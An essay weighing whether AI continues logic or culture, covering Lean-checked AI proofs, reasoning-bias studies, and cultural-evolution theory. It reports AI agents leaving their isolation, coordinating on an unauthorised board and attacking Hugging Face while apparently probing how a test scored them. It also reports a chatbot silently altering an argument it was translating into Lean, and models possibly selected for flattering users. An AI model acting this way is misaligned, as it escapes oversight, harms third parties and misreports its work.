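In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. It took much longer. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP, which applied explicit rules, settled a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Thirty years later, a model that had learned from examples began to produce such proofs in large numbers.

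On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, so it published results on about 9% of them.

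Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone writes the numbers as 2m and 2n and gives m + n as half the sum. Lean confirms that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), regardless of how the person thought of m + n. It would reject the proof if they gave m × n instead.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but was concerned about the majority that Lean had not checked. Within a day, OpenAI had already withdrawn three manuscripts because a wrong sign in one undermined all three, and had revised another fourteen, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719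 novel mathematical proofs*. The same article notes that a Lean proof doesn't establish that a result is new or important.

A valid Lean proof doesn't establish that the written argument it was translated from is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to translate a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. The chatbot used the correct form, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid Lean proof. The theorem was true, but a reader who trusted the Lean proof might have accepted the faulty argument too.

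Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a more famous case. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. One step in the paper bounds a quantity by using four extra derivatives (rates of change) of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five, which makes it too weak to confirm that step. Bastounis and colleagues did not claim that the paper was wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

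People also have to check that the formal theorem is the one they care about. In late October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, "exists" in a rigorous sense. After the Lean code came out, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes only a weak kind of existence. He says the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes this kind unless the solver also proves further properties. If he is right, the announcement could be misleading even if every step of the proof is valid.

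### Is the logic in the model or the checker?

Lean, the proof checker, continues logic more clearly than the model does. It applies explicit rules to symbols without regard to their meaning, as Frege's rules require. The model finds a proof worth checking, and if it passes, Lean guarantees the result, but only for what the formal statement covers.

A finished proof is limited evidence of how reliable the model is on its own, because a checker such as Lean may have caught its errors. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, it has only a 0.004% chance of completing a 1,000-step proof without an error. If Lean checks each step and the model can retry those that fail, it will probably finish. Developers can also use the checker's results in training. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof by reinforcement learning on proofs that Lean had verified, so the logic in the checker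 shaped what the model learned.

To find out how well models follow logic without a checker, researchers give them arguments whose logical form conflicts with common knowledge. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid although its conclusion is false. (It assumes that canines exist.) "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow. A pure logician would find such arguments no harder than others. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built 1,280 arguments of this kind and tested several models on part of the set. These are the shares that one of them, Qwen2.5-32B, judged correctly:

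| Argument | Answering at once | Writing out its reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100% | 99% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 68% | 87% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98% | 100% |

When the model answered immediately, it scored about 35 percentage points higher if judging by the conclusion's truth would give the right answer than if it would give the wrong one. Writing out the reasoning reduced this gap to under 10 points, and to just over one point in another model, Qwen3-14B.

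Bertolazzi and colleagues also averaged the model's internal numbers over the arguments it classified as valid, did the same for those it classified as invalid, and subtracted one average from the other. The result was a direction for "valid", and they found one for "true" in the same way. The two directions were quite similar, scoring between 0.53 and 0.64 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding the "true" direction to the model's internal numbers could change whether it classified an argument as valid. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and good evidence that the model mixes up validity and truth, which logicians keep separate.

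Stronger models may be less prone to this problem. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 arguments. Twelve did better when the logically correct answer matched common belief, but for the best models the gap was less than two points. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system meant to remove the problem by combining a language model with formal verification.

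Some models now have the opposite bias. Under textbook logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Since 2 + 2 is not 5, it follows that if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside. Hardly anyone outside a logic class would accept this. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) gave 20 such inferences to four models trained to reason at length, and the models accepted nearly all of them. Telling the models to use common sense helped only partly. So language models can favour familiar content or textbook form, depending on how they are trained and whether they write out their steps. A model can learn to follow logic, more or less well, but logic is not the principle on which it works.

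*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) goes further, arguing that a model's inferences are purely statistical and only resemble reasoning. It also argues that when models outperform people, they have often just fitted common patterns too closely. This poorly explains a Lean-checked proof of a previously unsolved problem. A statistical method of choosing the next word can still produce valid steps, just as a mathematician's hunch can lead to a valid proof.

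### What remains of Leibniz's project

Leibniz wanted an art of discovery and an art of judgment, in one notation that would cover every subject. Lean provides an art of judgment, but mostly for mathematics, and only after someone has found a proof. Turing proved that no machine can settle every question by calculation, even within logic. Language models help with discovery on any subject, but in ordinary language, which Leibniz hoped to replace, and without the guarantee of correctness he wanted.

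In mathematics, a model and a checker together come closer to what he wanted than anything before them. This is a reason to say that the combination partly fulfils his project, but not that AI completes it. The combination helps much less outside mathematics. A manager and a union who disagree about closing a factory can't use Lean to settle the question until they agree on what counts as a fair reason to close it, and that may be what they disagree about.

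## The claim that AI continues culture and its evolution

Language models learned from the kind of ordinary writing that Leibniz hoped to replace, so people who say that AI continues culture start from a better description of these models than people who say it continues logic. But they often conflate two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that large models are a cultural and social technology, like print or a census. The second is that AI is a new stage in the evolution of culture.

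### Summaries of things too big to grasp

In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2025) uses "cultural technology" only for things that change how people pass on what they know. This definition excludes the steam engine, even though it changed culture enormously. It includes Wikipedia, though Farrell and colleagues think Wikipedia's effects may be limited.

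Their argument starts from the fact that modern societies are too complicated for anyone to understand in detail. People therefore rely on prices, election results, census categories and figures such as gross domestic product. Each of these is a coarse-graining, a summary that keeps some features of a complex thing and discards the rest. Large models do the same for what people have written and drawn, and let people rearrange it, for example by turning a plain argument into flowery metaphors.

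Such summaries are lossy, meaning nobody can reconstruct the original from them. Suppose each of the ten families in one village earns $30,000 a year, while in another village nine families earn $10,000 and one earns $210,000. Both villages average $30,000, so a government that helps only villages with a low average will miss the nine poor families.

A summary can also favour some people over others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted wheat into grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Suppose the top grade allowed up to 2% dirt. The owner of a grain elevator, a large storehouse, could pay full price for two loads with 1% dirt and a low price for one with 4%, then mix them and sell it all as top grade, because the mixture would contain 2% dirt. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how. Farrell and his co-authors expect a similar conflict between writers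 and the companies that own large models, because the companies profit if they get the writers' work cheaply.

Shalizi explains that a language model loses information by treating contexts that look different as similar, which also lets it answer questions nobody has asked before. If someone writes that her tortoise Bertrand has stopped eating, the model can draw on what people have written about other tortoises. But if Bertrand belongs to a rare species with unusual needs, she may get advice that suits a common one. Farrell and colleagues therefore expect models to be more accurate in situations that are common in their training data than in rare or new ones.

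Shalizi compares the models with the paper card catalogues that once led library users to other people's books. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. He thinks fearing that such models will become uncontrollable makes about as much sense as fearing the same of card catalogues.

In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) argues that much of human culture is formulaic. Scientists, for example, write their papers in a standard order, which helps readers quickly find which chemicals they used. He argues that such formulas are traditions, and that generative AI is therefore mechanised tradition. He doesn't mean that the models are trivial.

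### The singer or the song

The best-studied formulas come from epic poetry. In the 1930s Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded singers in Yugoslavia who performed epics thousands of lines long without memorising them word for word. The singers built each line as they sang, from stock phrases that fitted the metre. Homer's poems show signs of the same method. Achilles is "swift-footed" in some lines and "godlike" in others, partly depending on how many syllables are left to fill in the line.

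*An Annotated Reading of ‘The Singer of Tales’ in the LLM Era* (2025) asks whether the singer is the right comparison for a language model. It objects that two popular alternatives, a blurry copy of the web and a mirror of society, don't name a mechanism. In *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung*, Farrell prefers to compare the models with the storytelling tradition, a large body of shared material that people draw on to produce particular stories.

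This difference in the mapping matters because a singer is an agent, who watches his listeners and shortens the song if they look bored, and a tradition can't do that. If we start by comparing the model with the tradition, we will conclude that it isn't an agent, and if we start with the singer, we may conclude that it is. To avoid assuming the answer, we have to ask which of the singer's abilities the model has.

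### Whether a summary can be an agent

People are quick to see agents where there are none. Farrell, in *Large language models are cultural technologies*, cites the anthropologist Scott Atran, who thinks we evolved to detect predators and other people from slight signs, and so also see faces in clouds and gods behind thunder. Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors to Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit, characters through whom storytellers passed on what they knew. Our readiness to see agents is a good reason to distrust the impression that a chatbot has intentions. But it also helps us detect real dogs and burglars, so being easily fooled doesn't show that we are wrong about any particular machine.

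Every agent relies on lossy summaries, so the comparison with prices and censuses doesn't settle whether a large model is an agent either. A driver remembers a few turnings and forgets most of the houses. Macaques signal submission to stronger members of the troop, which saves them from remembering every fight. A large model could therefore be both a lossy summary and an agent, or part of one.

The argument has to rest on other features. According to Farrell and colleagues, intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. They say large models only sample and generate text and images, and that more data and computing power won't change this. They also say the models produce false statements because they have no conception of truth and falsity. That is probably too strong, since Bertolazzi and colleagues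 found a direction in a model's internal numbers that distinguishes true conclusions from false ones.

Shalizi denies that telling a model to be an agent makes it one. The instruction only makes the model produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. He says a model doesn't even have a goal in the way a thermostat does.

This is a fair account of a model that only continues text, but developers now put models in a loop. The model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the result is added to the text the model uses to write its next command. If the task is to make a program pass ten tests and three fail, the model changes the code and runs the tests again. If someone breaks the program halfway through, the model will often repair it, much as a thermostat turns the heating back on after someone opens a window. By Shalizi's comparison, the whole system then has a modest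 kind of goal. It still falls short of the account in the *Science* article, because people supplied the goal and the model's numbers usually stay the same when the task ends.

Shalizi also describes how Simon and Newell ran the Logic Theorist in January 1956, before they had a computer to run it on. They wrote its subroutines on index cards and gave them to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person did only what their card required, and together they proved theorems. Shalizi uses the story to show how alike a program and an organisation can be. It also shows that a group can do what none of its members is doing alone, so we can't infer that a system is unable to plan just because each of its steps only predicts a word.

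By 2026 such systems could work on long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with 16 hours being the most that METR's tests could measure reliably.

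The agents that broke into Hugging Face that July did much more than a card catalogue can. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them. Shalizi could reply that they were producing the sort of text that hackers write, but computers ran that text as commands, so Hugging Face had to deal with it as it would with an attack by people.

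The break-in doesn't refute the claim about scaling, because besides making the models larger, developers had given them tools and trained them to complete tasks. Farrell and colleagues also allowed that some artificial system could one day have an agent's abilities, since human brains do. But the break-in does undermine their advice to study print and markets instead of worrying about agents, because that advice depended on agents remaining hypothetical.

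Denying that a system is an agent also doesn't show that it is safe. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell follows Shalizi in describing markets and bureaucracies as systems that have a drive to expand but no purpose, and that can ruin people without being able to care.

### Learning without human examples

A program can contain a summary of human behaviour and still act differently from people, as the Go program AlphaGo did in 2016. Its developers had trained it on about 30 million positions from human games to predict which move a person would make, and then had it play against itself. Against Lee Sedol, it played a move that commentators took for a mistake. Its model of human play gave that move a probability of about 1 in 10,000, but AlphaGo chose it because its search and its experience of playing itself indicated that the move was good.

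The next versions, AlphaGo Zero and then AlphaZero, learned without human games. They started from the rules and made random moves at first. In each position the program searched ahead, and training made the moves that ranked highly in the search more likely next time. The results of the games also improved its estimates of who was winning. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. People invented Go, so the program depended partly on culture, but it wasn't summarising how people play.

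AlphaZero is a counterexample to the claim that all AI is a cultural technology. The *Science* article made this claim only about large models, and Farrell and Shalizi have since said that their focus on language models leaves out other important uses of AI, such as predicting how proteins fold. This restriction is reasonable, but it means their argument doesn't cover systems that combine AlphaZero's way of learning with a language model.

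Developers have already begun to combine them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model trained on text and rewarded it for correct final answers and proper formatting, without showing it how people reason through such problems. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Farrell and colleagues say reinforcement learning is another way models depend on human judgment, but this is less true when a program checks the answers rather than people rating them. Shalizi grants in a footnote that developers can deliberately train a model away from the patterns in its texts, and he thinks the possibilities are huge.

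How far it can move is disputed. Suppose a model uses an unusual but effective method in one of every 10,000 solutions, and each round of training multiplies the odds of its using that method by ten. After four rounds, the model will use the method about half the time. But training can't reward the method until the model has hit on it at least once.

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the original models solved as many problems or more. This supports the view that this training mostly brings out what the model had already learned from text. Researchers at Nvidia then trained a model for longer and reported that it solved some problems on which the original had failed every time. So it seems that the comparison with a catalogue will fit less well the more of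 this training developers do.

### New theorems and a disputed enzyme

In *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (Conversations with Tyler, October 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that AI systems were already making small discoveries that had not been on the Internet. Gopnik answered that people have left many examples of how to work through mathematical problems, and that models find the patterns in these steps and reproduce them elsewhere. She compared the models to a child who has learned the formula for multiplication.

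An episode earlier that month fit her view well. An OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a list of Erdős's problems, replied that he had marked them as open only because he didn't know of a solution. The model had worked like a good library catalogue, finding published papers that he had missed.

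Three months later, AI systems proved a statement on Bloom's list for which nobody could find an earlier proof. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that they had done it more or less autonomously, although people did find similar results proved by similar methods. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. Most of these problems are unpublished, so a model can't look up the answers. Together with the proofs that OpenAI released in October, these results show that a model can do more than return what somebody has already written.

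New proofs by AI models don't rule out Gopnik's view, because applying a familiar pattern of reasoning to a new problem can produce a new theorem. Mathematicians often work this way too. Farrell and colleagues even hoped that large models would reveal connections nobody had noticed. A new proof is therefore not evidence against their view unless they say beforehand which kinds of discovery a model can't make.

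Gopnik said she would be impressed by a system that designs experiments and finds out something new about the world. Children do this constantly. She has a video of her son at about two with a spoon and an avocado, banging the avocado and turning it over to see what happens. Farrell explains that, on this view, models are poor at discovering causes because they don't learn from direct contact with the physical world. This view can be tested in biology but not in mathematics, since a proof needs no contact with the physical world. Cowen thought that AI was already designing experiments in biology.

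In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). But a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). If Claude relied on those findings, it was at least partly passing on what people had told it, as a cultural technology does. If it proposed an experiment that hadn't occurred to the group, and the result was new, that would come much closer to what Gopnik asked for. To tell which happened, we would need a dated record of what the researchers told Claude and what it suggested. A better test would use a question on which nobody had shared findings, and let the model choose the experiments.

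### What the history of print leads us to expect

The comparison with earlier technologies has been a better guide to how AI affects people. Farrell and colleagues recall Max Weber's fear that markets and bureaucracies would make life more uniform, and Mill's view that trade would expose people to different ways of living. They expect a similar dispute over AI, and think that models might increase uniformity because they reproduce what is common. In an experiment published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories resembled one another more. All the AI ideas came from the same model, so the experiment did not test Farrell and colleagues' suggestion that several different models could preserve variety.

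The comparison also draws attention to readers. Farrell describes a hypothesis called modal drift, which holds that people are fairly good at noticing when others try to mislead them but poor at noticing a model's mistakes, because a model's wrong answers are usually still likely ones. If a little-known novelist was born in Peru but lived in Spain, the model may give Spain as her birthplace, and readers may find this easier to believe than the truth.

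Some people think calling AI a "cultural technology" plays it down, but Underwood argues in *A more interesting upside of AI* that culture is not a poor substitute for general intelligence. In his view, humans aren't vastly more intelligent than bonobos, and we became so much more powerful because language let us coordinate and pass on what we know. Writing then let people survey language and build with it, and he thinks models will let them do something similar with styles and habits of thought. For example, users of the image generator Midjourney can choose between pairs of pictures to create a code for a style that has no name, then make the style stronger or weaker in later pictures.

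### Lewontin's conditions

The second claim, that AI is a new stage of cultural evolution, needs a different kind of evidence. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin listed three requirements for a population to evolve by natural selection: its members must vary, offspring must resemble their parents in the features that vary, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. He didn't mention DNA, so ideas or programs could qualify, and if they do, the replicator equation may describe them.

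Farrell says that Gopnik's view can draw on a Darwinian picture of this kind, in which people copy some knowledge more or less accurately and let other knowledge wither. Errors can survive, but on average what survives should be somewhat useful. For AI, we have to ask what is varying and being copied, and there are at least four candidates. (A model's weights are the adjustable numbers that it acquires in training.)

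| What might evolve | How it varies | How it gets copied | Why some versions spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Wording and ideas | People quote them and models learn from them | Readers share some more than others |
| Prompts | Instructions to a model | People copy and paste them | People keep the ones that work |
| Weights | The values of the numbers | Exactly as a file, less exactly through further training | Developers build on some models more often |
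| Habits | Ways of playing, speaking or working | People imitate each other and machines | They succeed, or they are fashionable |

Ordinary training is not in the table because it has no population of competing copies. The four candidates can behave quite differently. For example, a prompt can spread around the world unchanged in a day, while a habit of speech may take years to spread and change along the way.

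### Why memetics failed

People have tried before to turn an analogy with genes into a science of culture. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins proposed the meme, a unit of culture such as a tune or a catchphrase that spreads from brain to brain. Supporters of the idea founded the *Journal of Memetics* in 1997, but it closed in 2005. Bruce Edmonds had earlier challenged memeticists to produce results, and in the journal's last issue he concluded that the analogy had failed to produce them.

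One difficulty was that nobody could say what counted as one meme. It might be Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or just its first four notes. Memeticists also often explained a meme's success by calling it good at spreading, which is true of every successful meme. Without an independent measure of what makes a meme spread, they couldn't have predicted which memes would succeed.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber also denies that most culture is copied the way genes are. As Farrell explains, Sperber thinks people reshape what they hear to fit their expectations, so stories converge on certain forms, which he calls points of attraction. Suppose everyone who retells a story brings its length halfway to 100 words. A story of 300 words will shrink to 200, 150 and then 125, while one of 20 words will grow to 60, 80 and then 90. After a few more retellings they will be almost the same length, although no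 version has outcompeted another.

A 2025 study by Jérémy Perez and colleagues found something similar when language models retold texts in chains, with each model working on the previous one's version. Properties such as positivity and toxicity tended to drift towards particular levels, and the drift was stronger when the instructions left the models more freedom. This is attraction in Sperber's sense, because the versions did not compete. Anyone who saw only the final texts might have thought that selection had favoured them.

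### How the analogy became a research programme

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson were more successful because they began with how people learn. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), they turned different ways of learning into equations and worked out what would happen to a whole population. One example is conformity, a tendency to copy the majority more often than its size alone would lead us to expect. If a share p of people follow some practice, the next generation's share is

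new share = p + D × p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

where D measures the strength of the tendency. If D is 0.5, a practice that 60% of people follow will rise to 62.4%, and one that 40% follow will fall to 37.6%. A useful novelty may therefore die out if few people have adopted it, unless it is so much better that people copy it for that reason. Researchers can measure D by seeing how people respond to majorities of different sizes, without first knowing which practice will win.

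Their approach doesn't require a meme that people copy exactly. Suppose that 1,000 apprentices each try to match the average length of the arrows around them, and miss it by about 5 centimetres in either direction. If their mistakes are random, most of them cancel out, so the next generation's average will typically differ from the old one by only 5 ÷ √1,000, or about 0.16 centimetres. A population can therefore preserve a tradition accurately even if its members are poor at copying. Sperber's objection still matters when the mistakes are all in the same direction.

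Such models also led to experiments. One prediction was that larger groups should keep complicated techniques more easily, because someone is more likely to learn each one well. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this with 366 men who played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Larger groups were more likely to preserve the method for making a complicated fishing net. The prediction could have failed this test, although such an experiment can't show that group size explains the tools of real societies, which researchers still dispute. Boyd and Richerson had turned the comparison with genes into a theory, much as Darwin had done with the comparison to pigeon breeding.

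### When copying becomes cheap

A 1988 model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers bears directly on what might happen when people ask chatbots instead of finding things out themselves. Suppose correct information is worth 10, but the effort of checking the facts yourself reduces that to 6. Copying someone else takes no effort, but you get nothing if the information is out of date. When few people copy, they nearly always copy someone who has checked, so they get close to 10. As more people copy, they more often copy other copiers, and more of the information is out of date. People keep switching to copying until copied information is right only 60% of the time, which makes copying worth 6 as well. The group is then no better off than if nobody could copy.

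Farrell and colleagues make the same general point when they say imitation would be useless without innovation. But Rogers's model also shows how to avoid the problem. Boyd and Richerson later showed that copying can make the whole group better off if people copy when the answer seems reliable and check when it doesn't.

There are signs that AI is replacing some of the original sources. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT came out, compared with similar sites in places or subjects where ChatGPT was less available or less useful. To confirm the prediction of Rogers's model, we would also need to find that answers about new software were becoming less accurate, which may not happen if companies pay experts to write answers or if AI models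 test the software themselves.

### Go players and other imitators

The best evidence that people learn from machines comes from Go. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves made by professional players between 1950 and 2021, and used a program much stronger than any person to estimate how good each move was. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then improved sharply after AlphaGo. Players also became more inventive, with new strategies appearing in 63% of games in 2015 and 88% in 2018.

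These habits come close to meeting Lewontin's conditions. Players vary in how they open a game, they learn openings from each other and from programs, and they have reason to keep the ones that win. We can't be certain that AI caused the whole improvement, since nobody assigned it to players at random. But the timing and particular moves are consistent with its influence. Professionals had long considered it a mistake to invade a corner very early in the game, but they began doing so after seeing strong programs do it.

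People don't always keep what a machine has taught them. In an earlier experiment, Levin Brinkmann and colleagues had chains of people solve a planning problem, each after seeing the previous solution, and put an algorithm into some of the chains. The algorithm did better than most people by accepting an early loss for a larger gain later. The people directly after it also did better, but the benefit soon disappeared further down the chain. If each person had kept half of the previous solver's advantage, only about 3% of the algorithm's advantage would have been left after five people. Go players are better placed than these participants were, because they can consult the program again and see who wins.

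Habits of speech have no such score. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues studied about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes, and found that words ChatGPT tends to favour, such as "delve", abruptly became more common in speech after the chatbot's release. Some speakers may have been reading chatbot-written scripts, so spontaneous conversation is better evidence of a changed habit. Even in conversation, the words may have spread because people kept hearing them, even if they were no more useful than the words they replaced.

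### The third replicator

In the late 2000s, the psychologist Susan Blackmore made the much stronger claim that a third replicator, after genes and memes, was emerging in information that machines copy, vary and select without people. If all three steps happen outside human brains, she thinks, the process will favour whatever gets copied, whether or not this is good for us.

In *Machine Culture*, Brinkmann and colleagues (2023) are more cautious. They define machine culture as culture that machines transmit or produce, and argue that machines now affect each step in cultural evolution. AlphaZero produced new strategies, chatbots pass on information, and recommendation systems influence which videos people see. People can still take part in every step, so this claim is much easier to defend than Blackmore's. But it is mainly a way of organising questions, and the evidence has to come from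 studies like the one on Go.

If weights are the third replicator, we should be able to find family trees. Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg (2025) looked for them among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, where developers often download a model, train it further and publish the result. Models in the same family resembled each other, but two models with the same parent tended to be more alike than a parent and its child. Random mutation would produce the opposite. If each child changed 5 of 100 features at random, it would differ from its parent in 5 and from its sibling in nearly 10. The siblings were more alike because developers changed them in the same direction, for example by dropping languages other than English. This looks more like Sperber's attraction than like random variation followed by selection.

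AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, fits Lewontin's conditions much better. Language models propose changes to a computer program, another program scores the results, and higher-scoring versions are more likely to become the starting point for further changes. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64, and mathematicians had got this down to 49 with a method from 1969. In AlphaEvolve, machines do the copying, varying and selecting, as Blackmore's definition requires.

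But people wrote the test that AlphaEvolve's programs had to pass, so the system is closer to selective breeding than to natural selection. People also select among models when they choose which one to download or which chatbot to pay for. Their choices may favour models that flatter users, as breeders have favoured dogs with faces too flat to breathe easily. This gives no reason to expect models that spread while harming everybody who uses them, since people can stop choosing those.

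Blackmore's prediction would be more worrying for systems in which no person does the choosing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are the nearest example so far, because they exchanged messages and no person decided which ones the others should follow. Researchers with access to the messages could check where each tactic started, whether agents altered it as they passed it on, and whether they adopted the altered versions more often. If tactics that no person had suggested spread and improved in this way, the agents would have had a small evolving culture of their own that lasted only a few days.
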